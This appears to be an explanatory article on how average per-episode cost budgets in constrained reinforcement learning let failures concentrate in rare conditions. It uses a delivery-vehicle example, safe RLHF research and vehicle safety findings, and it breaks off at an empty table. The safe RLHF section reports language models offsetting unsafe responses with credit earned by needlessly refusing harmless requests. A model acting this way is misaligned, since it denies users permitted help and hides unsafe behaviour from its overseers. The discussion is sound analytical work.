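# Average per-episode cost budgets and the risk they hide in rare deployment conditions

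## What a per-episode cost budget measures

A per-episode cost budget is an upper limit on the average harm or rule-breaking that an automated system may cause in one complete run of its task, such as a delivery, a taxi trip or a conversation with a customer. The term comes from safe reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error while the designer limits some measure of damage. Software engineers have set similar targets for failure rates since at least the 1980s. Because the limit applies to an average, a system can stay within it and still fail often in conditions it rarely encounters.

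### Policies, episodes and costs

In reinforcement learning, a learner called the agent interacts with an environment step by step. At each step, the agent observes the environment's state and picks an action, and the environment returns a new state and a number, the reward, that scores the situation (Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024, *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*). The agent's policy maps each state to a probability for every action. Training adjusts the policy to increase total reward over the long run. For a delivery vehicle, the state would include position, speed and sensor readings, the actions would be steering and braking, and the reward might be a point for each parcel that arrives on time.

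An episode is one complete run, from a starting state until the task ends or time runs out. Each step can carry a cost as well as a reward. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) uses the usual convention, in which the cost of a step is a non-negative number that measures undesirable behaviour, and the cost of an episode is the sum of the costs of its steps.

Keeping cost separate from reward lets the designer state directly how much cost is tolerable and leaves the training method to work out how to weigh collisions against parcels. The designer could instead subtract a penalty for each collision from the reward and train on the difference, but would then have to decide in advance how many parcels a collision is worth and hope that the resulting policy is safe enough.

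### The constrained Markov decision process

The standard way to write this down starts from the Markov decision process, which consists of the states, the actions, the reward, and the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next. ("Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, whatever came before.) A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, adds the cost and a limit $d$. The problem is then

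$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[C] \le d,$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $R$ the total reward of an episode, $C$ its total cost, and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ the average over the episodes that the policy produces. Among all policies whose average cost is at most $d$, the designer wants the one with the highest average reward. The number $d$ is the cost budget.

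Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, trace the framework to a 1999 book by the mathematician Eitan Altman and call it the prevalent formalism in the field. *SGPC* (2026), which proposes a new training method, also starts from this constrained problem. Altman had telecommunications in mind. In *Applications of Markov Decision Processes in Communication Networks*, he describes networks that accept a session under a contract, with guaranteed bounds on measures such as delay and the probability of losing data. Promising an average arguably makes sense there, because a session carries many packets and losing one does little damage. The mathematics is the same for vehicle trips, but a single collision can do serious harm.

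A policy can satisfy the constraint and still exceed the budget in some episodes. Tetteh and Fleming give the example of a budget of 25 and a policy that has zero cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten. The average cost is 10, which is within the budget, but one episode in ten costs four times the budget. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the constraint also doesn't make each action safe. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez list stricter constraints, such as limits on the probability that an episode's cost passes some threshold and limits that must hold at every time step. Other researchers constrain the average cost of the worst episodes.

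### When the cost is 0 or 1

The budget is easiest to read when an episode costs 1 if it fails and 0 if it does not. The average cost is then

$$\mathbb{E}[C] = 1 \cdot \Pr(\text{failure}) + 0 \cdot \Pr(\text{no failure}) = \Pr(\text{failure}),$$

so a budget of $d = 0.001$ allows, on average, one failed episode in a thousand. With such a cost the average also fixes how cost is spread over episodes: if the mean is 0.001, then one episode in a thousand costs 1 and the rest cost nothing. What it leaves out is where the failures fall.

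Whether the budget can be read as a probability of failure depends on two details of the cost function. First, each episode must count as a failure at most once. In *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Berducci and Grosu (2022) ensure this by ending the episode at the first safety violation. One reason they give is that this makes it easy to choose a threshold with a probabilistic meaning. Many benchmarks instead count repeated violations. The tasks that Tetteh and Fleming evaluated run for up to 1,000 steps and add up the violations, so their budget of 25 is a number of violations, not a probability.

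Much of the literature also discounts costs, multiplying the cost at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ slightly below 1, so that later events count for less. Berducci and Grosu accordingly describe their measure as a failure probability discounted over time. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a failure at step 100 adds only about 0.37 to the discounted cost. If all failures came at that step, a policy that exactly met a discounted budget of 0.001 would fail in about 2.7 episodes per thousand instead of 1. Anyone who wants the budget to represent a failure rate should therefore check it against undiscounted costs. All costs below are undiscounted.

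People who know nothing about a policy can still discuss its probability of failure and check it by counting. Musa and Ackerman (1989) made this case for software in *Quantifying Software Validation*, arguing that once customers and engineers agree on what a failure is and how often the product may fail, they can talk "quantitatively and concretely" about quality, and so about what it costs. According to Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, safety assessors use the probability of failure per demand in fields as different as nuclear power and autonomous vehicles, where a "demand" may be a trip, a mission or a single traffic scenario. The assessor also decides what counts as a failure, such as a crash, a near-miss or a human takeover.

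The budget can be interpreted only if these choices are written down. A limit of 0.001 failures per trip allows an average of ten failures a day in a fleet that makes 10,000 trips a day. Whether that is tolerable depends on whether a failure is a scraped kerb or an injured cyclist.

### What the average runs over

The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over both the state in which the episode starts and the random disturbances that follow, as *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) makes explicit. For a delivery vehicle, the starting state includes the hour, the weather and the street. The disturbances are events such as a pedestrian stepping off the kerb or a gust rocking the vehicle. If the policy picks actions at random, the expectation averages over that randomness too.

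An episode's context, $x$, is the set of conditions under which it takes place. For a vehicle, these are light, weather and place; for a chatbot, the type of user may matter more. Conditions can change during an episode, so the assessor needs a rule for classifying it. If a trip that starts in dry weather counts as a dry trip, a shower halfway through is treated as random variation within the episode, and any failures during it are included in the dry-weather figures.

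The operational profile is the list of contexts with the share of episodes $p_x$ that falls in each. Musa and Ackerman used the term for a program's inputs and their relative frequencies. In their test procedure, testers draw test cases in proportion to those frequencies so that the failure rate in testing matches the rate in the field. The model claim in their article is about failure-free operation "in a probabilistically defined environment", and it would have no definite meaning without that qualification.

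The operational design domain is a related idea from the vehicle industry. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, defines it as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system is "specifically designed to function", including limits on environment, geography and time of day. In practice, it sets where and when the system is permitted to operate. The draft guidance to the first global rules for fully autonomous driving also covers operational design domains, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs. A UN forum approved those rules in June 2026, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported.

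Zhao and colleagues describe an operational design domain as an operational profile without the frequencies. A domain that includes rain at night includes it whether the vehicle meets those conditions on half its trips or on one in two hundred, but the average per-episode cost depends on how often it meets them. A vehicle may also meet conditions outside the domain. BSI (2023) has a separate term, target operational domain, for the conditions that a vehicle may actually meet where its operator deploys it.

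With contexts that do not overlap and together cover every episode, the average splits into a sum. Let $q_x$ be the conditional failure rate, the probability that an episode fails given that it takes place in context $x$. By the law of total probability,

$$\mathbb{E}[C] = \sum_x p_x\, q_x .$$

If costs can take values other than 0 or 1, the same formula holds with the average cost in context $x$ in place of $q_x$. The formula weights each context by how common it is.

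Zhao and colleagues use this sum for driving scenarios, but it also works for other systems. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language models that read a chemical's official hazard statements off a web page. The paper declares a profile of 20% chemicals with a single statement and 80% chemicals with two or more. The weakest of the three models tested failed in none of 20 runs on the first group and in 30 of 70 on the second. Weighting those raw rates by the profile gives a failure rate of about 34%. If the two shares were swapped, the same model would have a failure rate of about 9%. The rates are rough because the runs covered only nine chemicals, but every average failure rate depends on the profile in exactly this way.

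### A delivery vehicle with a budget of 0.001

In an example with invented figures, the operator of an autonomous delivery vehicle sets a cost budget of $d = 0.001$ per trip. A trip costs 1 if it includes a safety failure and 0 otherwise. Every trip falls into one of four contexts. For now, we assume that each context's share of trips and failure rate are known exactly.

| Context ($x$) | Share of trips ($p_x$) | Conditional failure rate ($q_x$) | Contribution to the average ($p_x q_x$) | Trips per 100,000 | Expected failures per 100,000 trips |
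|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry day | 90% | 0.0002 | 0.00018 | 90,000 | 18 |
| Dry night | 7% | 0.001 | 0.00007 | 7,000 | 7 |
| Rainy day | 2.5% | 0.004 | 0.00010 | 2,500 | 10 |
| Rainy night | 0.5% | 0.1 | 0.00050 | 500 | 50 |
| **All trips** | **100%** | | **0.00085** | **100,000** | **85** |

The average is 0.00085, 15% below the budget, so the vehicle meets its requirement. Over 100,000 trips, an operator can expect to count about 85 failures, while the budget allows 100.

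On a rainy night, one trip in ten fails. That is 100 times the budget and 500 times the rate on a dry day, yet it adds only 0.0005 to the average because such trips are rare. The smaller a context's share of trips, the higher its failure rate can be before it shows in the average. A customer who orders only on rainy nights faces that one-in-ten failure rate, and the average of 0.00085, though correct, is of no use to them.

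### Why expected cost became the standard form

A per-episode cost budget is appealing partly because it is a single number. A designer can write it in a contract, and an assessor can compare it with one measured average.

The other part is mathematical. Write $m(s,a)$ for the expected number of times per episode that a policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. The average reward is then the sum of $m(s,a)\,r(s,a)$ over all states and actions, and the average cost is the sum of $m(s,a)\,c(s,a)$, where $r$ and $c$ are the reward and cost of a single step. Both are linear in $m$, and so are the conditions that make $m$ consistent with the environment's transitions between states. Finding the best policy under a budget is therefore a linear programme, a type of problem for which efficient solvers have existed for decades. Kushwaha and colleagues note that this works when the model of the environment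 is known and the number of states and actions is moderate, and that the optimal policy may have to choose some actions at random.

The randomness comes from mixing a cautious way of driving with a faster one. Suppose the cautious style fails in 0.0005 of trips and the faster one in 0.002. A vehicle that drives fast on a random third of its trips and cautiously on the rest has an average failure rate of exactly 0.001, which uses the whole budget and earns more reward than always driving cautiously.

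For larger problems, designers train the policy on reward minus cost times a multiplier $\lambda$. After each round, the method changes $\lambda$ in proportion to $\mathbb{E}[C] - d$, so $\lambda$ rises while the average cost is over budget and falls while it is under. Kushwaha and colleagues explain that, under suitable conditions, the right $\lambda$ leads to the same optimum as the original constrained problem. Tetteh and Fleming caution that this guarantee no longer holds when neural networks represent the policy, and that the multiplier then becomes a tuning device that may or may not bring the average cost within budget.

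They also observe that the update depends only on that difference, so two policies with the same average cost get the same correction however their costs are distributed. For the delivery vehicle, the difference is 0.00085 − 0.001 = −0.00015, so the method lowers $\lambda$. This reduces the penalty for a failure on every trip, including the rainy-night trips that already fail one time in ten.

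## How an average budget lets risk concentrate

### The highest failure rate one context can have

The delivery vehicle fails on one rainy-night trip in ten and still has 15% of its budget to spare. The budget does cap how much worse rainy nights could get, but the cap is high. No term in the sum $\sum_x p_x q_x$ can be negative, so no single term can be larger than the total. If the total is at most $d$, then $p_x q_x \le d$ for every context, and therefore

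$$q_x \le \frac{d}{p_x}.$$

For rainy nights this gives 0.001 / 0.005 = 0.2, so the budget allows a failure rate of up to 20% if the policy never fails anywhere else. The delivery vehicle already uses 0.00035 of the budget in its other three contexts, which leaves 0.00065, enough for a rainy-night failure rate of 13%.

| Context | Share of trips | Highest failure rate the budget allows ($d/p_x$) | Actual failure rate | Share of all failures |
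|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry day | 90% | 0.11% | 0.02% | 21% |
| Dry night | 7% | 1.4% | 0.1% | 8% |
| Rainy day | 2.5% | 4% | 0.4% | 12% |
| Rainy night | 0.5% | 20% | 10% | 59% |

If a context's share of trips is $d$ or less, $d/p_x$ is at least 1, and the budget does not limit failures in that context. For example, if one trip in a thousand is in fog, the vehicle could fail on every foggy trip and still meet a budget of 0.001.

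A budget of $d$ does limit the total share of trips that take place in bad contexts. By Markov's inequality, applied to the conditional failure rates, contexts with a failure rate of at least $t$ can account for at most $d/t$ of all trips. With a budget of 0.001, at most 1% of trips can take place in contexts where one trip in ten or more fails. This guarantee may be enough for a customer whose orders are a random sample of all trips, but it is much less useful to someone who works night shifts in a rainy city.

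Rainy nights account for 0.5% of the vehicle's trips and 59% of its failures. Someone reading the failure reports will quickly notice the pattern, but someone riding along on random trips will see a rainy night about once in 200 trips and a rainy-night failure about once in 2,000.

### When the mix of conditions changes

Suppose the share of rainy-night trips rises from 0.5% to 2%, and the share of dry-day trips falls from 90% to 88.5%. Moving a share $\delta$ of trips from context $y$ to context $x$ changes the average by $\delta\,(q_x - q_y)$. Here the change is 0.015 × (0.1 − 0.0002), or about 0.0015. The average rises from 0.00085 to about 0.00235, more than twice the budget, even though the same policy drives just as well as before in every context.

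A smaller shift could also break the budget. The vehicle is 0.00015 under budget, and that margin is gone once rainy nights reach about 0.65% of trips. A wet autumn or a contract with a late-night pharmacy could raise the share that far.

Vehicles in the same fleet can also face different mixes of conditions at the same time. Popov (2025), in *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)*, gives an example with five vehicles and five types of road condition. Each vehicle drives 100 miles without an accident, but one drives 45 of those miles in the riskiest condition and another only seven. Even with the same fleet-wide estimate of the accident rate in each condition, Popov's figures imply about 2.6 expected accidents per thousand miles for the first vehicle and 1.9 for the second. The accident rates are invented. Popov looked for real data,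 but the American, British and German accident databases did not record conditions in enough detail.

Popov also thinks that an average target would tempt a rational assessor to reduce risk in the conditions where a vehicle spends most of its time and to do less about conditions it will rarely meet. His extreme example is the Fukushima nuclear plant, where assessors judged an extreme tsunami so unlikely that a very high seawall seemed unnecessary.

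The strength of this temptation depends on what an improvement costs. Cutting the failure rate by one in 10,000 lowers the delivery vehicle's average 180 times as much on dry days as on rainy nights. But halving the rainy-night rate lowers the average by 0.00025, compared with 0.00009 for halving the dry-day rate. An engineer who could halve either rate for the same money should therefore start with rainy nights, even if only the average matters. Engineers start to neglect the rare context when its failures are expensive to remove.

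### One price for every failure

A similar comparison takes place inside constrained training. The multiplier $\lambda$ sets a price, in reward, on each unit of cost, and the price is the same in every context. Write $R_x(\pi)$ and $C_x(\pi)$ for the average reward and cost of policy $\pi$ within context $x$. For a given $\lambda$, training maximises

$$\sum_x p_x \big[ R_x(\pi) - \lambda\, C_x(\pi) \big].$$

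If the policy can recognise each context, and its choice in one doesn't restrict its choices in others, the sum is largest when every bracket is as large as possible. The best policy therefore maximises reward minus $\lambda$ times cost in each context separately. *Action-Centered Causal Bandits for Budget-Constrained Promotion Targeting* (2026) uses the same formula to decide which promotion to offer to which customer under a spending limit. The share $p_x$ multiplies the whole bracket, so for a given $\lambda$ it doesn't affect which action is best within a context. It matters only through $\lambda$, which must be high enough to keep the overall average within the budget.

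As a result, the policy uses its cost budget wherever a failure gains the most reward. This is the right way to allocate a marketing budget, and Lagrange multipliers have long been used for such problems. *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources*, a 1963 article by Hugh Everett, extended them to objectives that are not differentiable. But when the budget limits failures, the most efficient allocation may allow nearly all of them in one group of trips.

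In the delivery example, assume again that careful driving on dry days, dry nights and rainy days uses 0.00035 of the budget. The policy can use the remaining 0.00065 to make trips on rainy nights or to drive faster on dry days. It can also decline a rainy-night trip, which is a fallback, meaning a safe but less useful action.

| Use of the budget | Extra reward per trip | Extra probability of failure | Reward per failure | Budget used if done on every such trip |
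|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making a rainy-night trip instead of declining it | 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.0005 |
| Driving faster on a dry day | 0.01 | 0.002 | 5 | 0.0018 |

Rainy-night trips yield 10 units of reward per failure and fast driving only 5, so the optimal policy accepts every rainy-night trip before allowing any fast driving. These trips use 0.0005 of the budget. The remaining 0.00015 allows fast driving on one dry day in twelve, since 0.9 × 1/12 × 0.002 = 0.00015, and brings the average cost to exactly 0.001.

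An alternative policy declines all rainy-night trips and uses the whole 0.00065 for fast driving, which it can then do on about 36% of dry days. This policy and the optimal one both have 100 expected failures per 100,000 trips, so the budget does not distinguish between them. The alternative earns 325 units of extra reward. The optimal policy earns 575, but 50 of its expected failures fall on 500 trips.

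The multiplier $\lambda$ is 5 at the optimum. A rainy-night trip is then worth 1 − 5 × 0.1 = 0.5, so the policy makes it. Fast driving on a dry day is worth 0.01 − 5 × 0.002 = 0, so either speed is optimal. If $\lambda$ were slightly higher, the policy would never drive fast and would use only 0.00085 of the budget. If it were slightly lower, the policy would drive fast on every dry day and use 0.00265. Everett warns that multipliers do not always lead to a solution, and here the policy can use the budget exactly only by choosing at random between the two speeds.

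### What the result depends on

Under an average budget, failures concentrate where avoiding each one gives up the most reward, whether or not those conditions are rare. This will often be in difficult conditions, where the only safe option may be to give up the trip and its reward. But if a rainy-night trip earned 0.4 instead of 1, it would yield only 4 units of reward per failure, and the optimal policy would decline all such trips and drive fast on more dry days.

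How far risk can concentrate in a condition depends on how rare the condition is. If rainy nights made up 2% of trips, accepting all of them would use 0.002, twice the budget. The optimal policy would then accept only about a third of them and never drive fast. If they made up 0.5% of trips, the policy could accept all of them and stay within the budget.

A somewhat smaller budget would not help much either. Cutting it from 0.001 to 0.00085 would eliminate fast driving but change nothing on rainy nights. At 0.0006, the policy would still accept half of the rainy-night trips, and one in ten of those would fail. It would decline every rainy-night trip only if the budget fell to 0.00035, about a third of the original.

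Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh (2026), in *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection*, tested average budgets on a simulated four-rotor drone. Before each flight, their learner observes the drone's starting state and payload and picks one of six controllers. The cost is how far the drone overshoots its target height. When they tightened the average budget from 2 cm to 0.5 cm, the optimal multiplier, which is the weight on cost, rose from 0.11 to 6.04. They also note that the best policy under an average budget may exceed that budget in some contexts if it stays below it in others.

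Their main concern is a related problem, in which cost cancels out over time. Standard methods adjust the multiplier according to the running total of cost above or below the budget, so a cautious period early in training can pay for a careless one later. If a policy is alternately above and below the budget by the same amount, the total stays near zero although the policy exceeds the budget half the time. Pandit and colleagues set the multiplier afresh in each round from current cost estimates. On the quadrotor and on a simulated building, this made the total violation six to nine times lower than with two standard methods. But in the main version of their method, each round's cost is still an average over contexts, so high cost in one context can still cancel against low cost in another. (They also give a version that applies the budget in every context.)

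The argument about penalties assumed that the policy can behave independently in each context. This isn't quite true of a neural network, because the same parameters control the vehicle in all weathers, and a change that helps on rainy nights may make it slower on dry days. The training signal weights each context by its share of episodes, so when two contexts conflict, the common one has much more influence. The policy can then perform badly in rare contexts, even where the penalty for a failure would justify more caution. According to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), when a designer merges the constraints for all states into one and penalises it with a single multiplier, the policy is usually too cautious in safe states and still unsafe in dangerous ones.

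### Evidence from language models

The best measurements of this pattern come from Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*. They fine-tuned small language models, of up to about 7 billion parameters, on three tasks: refusing harmful requests, deciding when to call a software tool, and ranking text passages by relevance. In each task they compared a constraint on the average over all training examples, which has one multiplier, with a constraint on every example, which has a separate multiplier for each.

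Hounie and colleagues then looked at the worst 5% of test examples. On the ranking task, constraint loss for these examples averaged 120 with the average constraint and 2.4 with individual constraints. The figures were 18 and 9.4 for tool calling, and 0.31 and 0.09 for refusals. They interpret the ranking results as a sign that average constraints are met by a wide margin on easy examples and missed on hard ones.

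Making the average constraint stricter on the ranking task did not eliminate the large violations. Raising a fixed penalty reduced moderate violations but left the large ones nearly unchanged. This is what one would expect if the hard examples are the ones where complying sacrifices the most performance, as on the rainy nights above. However, the experiment sorts examples by how badly the model did on them and doesn't record how common each type is. It therefore supports the claim that risk collects in hard cases more directly than the claim that it collects in rare ones.

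### Earning credit from negative costs

The bound $q_x \le d/p_x$ assumes that no episode has a negative cost. A trip without a failure uses none of the budget and adds nothing to it. If some episodes can have negative costs, these can offset positive costs in other episodes, and the bound no longer holds.

Negative costs are common when training language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model to predict which responses people prefer, and fine-tune the language model to score well on it. Safe RLHF, a variant from 2023, adds a cost model that scores how harmful each response is. An episode is one prompt with its response. A positive cost means the response is unsafe, and a cost of zero or less means it is safe. Training then solves the standard constrained problem, usually with a budget of zero. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement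 Learning* (2026) still treats a limit on expected harmfulness as the usual set-up.

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, named this flaw "safety compensation", in which the negative costs of safe responses offset the positive costs of unsafe ones. In their example, the response to one prompt has a cost of −10 and the response to another has a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets the constraint even though half of its responses are unsafe.

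Credit from negative costs can hide far more risk than averaging alone. If costs can't be negative, a budget of zero means that no context can have any cost. If the cost of a response can go as low as −10, a context with a 0.5% share can have an average cost of up to 0.995 × 10 / 0.005 = 1,990 while the overall average stays at zero. The model can get these negative costs by being needlessly cautious, for instance by refusing harmless requests. Peng and colleagues therefore expect overly restrictive responses to some prompts and unsafe responses to others.

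Their remedy is to clip the cost of each response at zero before averaging. They replace $C$ with

$$\{C\}^+ = \max(C, 0),$$

so that a safe response costs nothing, however safe it is. In the example, the clipped costs are 0 and 5, with an average of 2.5, and the model no longer passes. Since the average of $\{C\}^+$ can be zero only if every response is safe, they show that the clipped problem is equivalent to requiring safety on every prompt. In practice, their algorithm splits each batch of responses in two. It trains on the safe ones for helpfulness alone and on the unsafe ones for helpfulness minus a penalty. The weight of the penalty grows for as long as unsafe responses occur, up to a maximum, and never goes down.

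Peng and colleagues tested this on two small models, Alpaca-7B from 2023 and Llama3.2-3B from 2024, which are far behind current models. The table compares their method with Safe RLHF, which constrains the average cost.

| Model | Training | Mean cost | Safe according to the cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Before safety training | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
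| Alpaca-7B | Average constraint | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| Alpaca-7B | Clipped penalty | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Before safety training | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Average constraint | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Clipped penalty | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

Under the average constraint, Llama3.2-3B had a mean cost of −6.92, well below the limit of zero, yet only 76.74% of its responses were safe. With clipping, 91.46% were safe. The model's average helpfulness score rose by 0.16 during training with clipping, whereas it fell by 1.20 under the average constraint.

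These figures show that a model can meet the average constraint while giving many unsafe responses. They are weaker evidence that clipping caused all of the improvement. On Llama3.2-3B, clipping also came with a much lower mean cost, so some of the gain may come from stronger pressure towards safety in general. On Alpaca-7B, where the two mean costs are close, the difference in the share of responses rated safe by the cost model is smaller, at 96.08% with clipping against 90.58% without. Because the same cost model was used in both training and evaluation, the GPT-4 ratings are a useful check. Clipping also does better by a wide margin on both models in those ratings, but the share of responses rated safe is far lower.

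Another experiment by Peng and colleagues separates the two explanations better. They started from a model whose average cost was below zero, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training under the average constraint did not make the model safer, because it already met the constraint. Training with the clipped penalty reduced the number of unsafe responses.

A strict enough average limit can also work, but it reduced helpfulness more than individual constraints did in Hounie and colleagues' refusal task. Both kinds of constraint could get the model to refuse every unsafe prompt in the test. The model's win rate on ordinary requests fell by 9% with the average constraint, compared with 5% with individual constraints.

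### Later work on safe RLHF

Peng and colleagues presented their paper at NeurIPS in 2025, and other researchers have since changed the constraint in different ways. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) also use a clipped penalty, but they clip the average cost instead of the cost of each response. The penalty is zero whenever the average is within the limit, so safe responses can still offset unsafe ones. They acknowledge that their method enforces safety "in expectation (not per-sample)" and argue that a constraint on every response would make training brittle.

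The same paper replaces the cost model with a classifier whose output lies between 0 and 1, citing accuracy. The older cost models learn by comparing pairs of responses, which can give a harmless response a positive cost because the other one was even safer. They also react to words such as "dangerous" regardless of context. The new scale also rules out negative costs, so one response can no longer offset the cost of another. Costs are still averaged, and the bound $d/p_x$ applies again.

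Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, object that the average is only one statistic of the cost distribution. They want the new model to be no more likely than a reference model to exceed any given level of cost. This condition, called first-order stochastic dominance, is hard to train for, so they use an approximation that adds up the improvements over the reference model. They note that a good score on this approximation doesn't by itself prove dominance.

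Their approach can rule out a model that has a low average cost but more extreme costs than the reference model. However, it doesn't account for which prompts the costs come from. When each cost is either 0 or 1, dominance only means that the model fails no more often on average than the reference model.

### Why clipping doesn't help with 0-or-1 costs

The delivery vehicle never earns credit, because its costs are never negative. Clipping at zero, as Peng and colleagues do, would therefore change nothing. An operator might try clipping at the budget instead, so that only cost above $d$ counts. A successful trip then scores 0 and a failed trip scores $1 - d$, which gives

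$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C - d,\, 0)\big] = (1-d)\,\Pr(\text{failure}).$$

With $d = 0.001$, this score is the ordinary failure rate multiplied by 0.999. The policy that accepts every rainy-night trip and the policy that declines every one both have a failure rate of 0.001, so both have a score of 0.000999. Requiring a score of zero would forbid all failures, and any positive limit would be another average budget.

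Clipping at the budget is more informative when costs vary in size. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits the clipped average, or excess cost, into how often episodes exceed the budget and how far over they go on average. In Ant, a simulated task, the paper's method exceeded the budget in 18.4% of episodes and an existing method in 35.6%. Both had an excess cost of about 2.2, because the new method's overruns averaged about 12 and the existing method's about 6. When costs are 0 or 1, every overrun is $1 - d$, so for a given budget the clipped average depends only on the failure rate.

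Clipping single outcomes also changes what counts as a violation. Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh describe it as a different and more pessimistic constraint than clipping the expected cost. The delivery vehicle's original average of 0.00085 is within its budget, so its clipped expected cost is zero. Clipping each trip separately gives about 0.00085, as if the vehicle had exceeded its budget. This score is positive for any policy that ever fails, and it doesn't depend on where the failures happen. The operator would have to clip each context's failure rate, as some methods for training under per-context limits do, to distinguish the policy that accepts rainy-night trips from the one that declines them.

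## Choosing which contexts to check

The delivery vehicle example gives four contexts, but a real operator has to choose them, and that choice determines which failures anyone will notice. If the operator had divided trips into "city centre" and "suburbs" instead, both groups would have contained some rainy nights, and neither failure rate would have looked alarming.

### Drawing up the list

The operator can start with a long list of candidate conditions from four sources:

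- The operational design domain supplies the first candidates, such as types of weather, roads and hours.
- A hazard analysis, in which engineers work through the ways the system could cause harm, can cover conditions that have never occurred, but only if the engineers think of them.
- Incident records cover what has already gone wrong, provided that someone wrote down the conditions.
- A list of the people affected should include those who never chose to use the system, such as pedestrians and cyclists.

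The next step is to check combinations of conditions that may interact. Checking every combination is impractical, since ten yes-or-no conditions give 1,024 combinations, most of them with hardly any trips. Rain and darkness are worth checking together because both reduce what a camera can see, and a wet road also reflects headlights. It is probably not worth checking rain together with the day of the week.

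Then the operator merges cells that behave alike. Drizzle at 9 p.m. and drizzle at 11 p.m. can share a cell if the same things go wrong in both, at about the same rate, and the operator would respond in the same way. It is best to decide which cells to merge before looking at the failure counts, because anyone who merges them afterwards can hide a bad cell by combining it with better ones.

Finally, the operator records each cell's share of episodes and who is exposed to it, since a cell that is rare overall may be common for some users. A cell for "everything else" completes the list, so the shares add up to 100%. Conditions with no data should stay on the list, with their failure rate marked as unknown.

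### Darkness and poor visibility

Pedestrian emergency braking, which warns a driver and then brakes if the car is about to hit someone, shows how much one condition can matter. *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark* (2022), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, used nearly 1,500 police-reported crashes to compare cars with and without the system. Cars with it had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes. An analysis of the nearly 650 crashes with known lighting and speed limits found that the system cut the odds of a crash by 32% in daylight and 33% under artificial light, but made no difference at night on unlit roads, when the car was turning, or where the speed limit was 50 mph or more.

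More than a third of fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night on unlit roads, according to IIHS's *Regulators should require pedestrian AEB that works in the dark* (2022). These conditions, in which the automatic emergency braking (AEB) system didn't help, probably make up a small share of distance driven, but they account for a large share of pedestrian deaths.

Which conditions matter depends on the equipment. IIHS ran its pedestrian test on eight small SUVs in full darkness, and performance was generally worse than in daylight. The exception was a Volkswagen that relied on radar alone, which did about as well in both conditions but was the worst of the eight in daylight. An operator who copies a list of contexts from a vehicle with different sensors may check the wrong ones.

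A list can also go out of date. The American Automobile Association (AAA) tested pedestrian braking at night in 2019 and again in 2025, and Carey's *Nighttime Safety Improved with Pedestrian Detection Effective Rates Rising* reports that the share of collisions avoided rose from 0% to 60%. In the later tests, described in AAA's *Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Evaluation* (2025), researchers also dressed the dummy in high-visibility clothing. This sometimes made the systems less likely to detect the dummy in the dark, according to Streetsblog USA's *‘Embarrassment’: Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Still Flawed at Night* (2025). Few engineers would have guessed that combination, and the people exposed to it include roadside workers, who wear such clothing for protection.

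The latest official investigation concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver assistance system that relies only on cameras. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, describes nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as sun glare and airborne dust or fog. FSD is supposed to detect when visibility is too poor for the cameras and warn the driver. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, it either did not detect the problem or gave no warning until immediately before impact. In March 2026 the agency moved the case to an engineering analysis, a more advanced stage of investigation, which covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles (NHTSA, 2026).

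The nine crashes justify adding glare to the list of contexts to check for any vehicle that depends on cameras, although they don't give a failure rate without mileage. NHTSA also notes that limits in Tesla's internal data and labelling may have led to under-reporting, so a short incident list for some condition may only mean that nobody could search for it.

### The dawn-and-dusk study

Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), in *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*, looked for conditions that are unusually common in the crashes of automated vehicles. They collected data on 2,100 crashes of vehicles with automated driving or driver assistance and about 35,100 crashes of human-driven vehicles. The crashes happened from 2016 to 2022, mostly in California.

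In their main analysis, Abdel-Aty and Ding matched each of 548 crashes of highly automated vehicles with five crashes of human-driven vehicles at the same or a similar location, on the same type of road, and controlled for day of the week and time of day. They estimated which features distinguish the automated vehicle's crash from its five matches and expressed the results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and a ratio above 1 means a feature is more typical of the automated vehicles' crashes.

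| Condition | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
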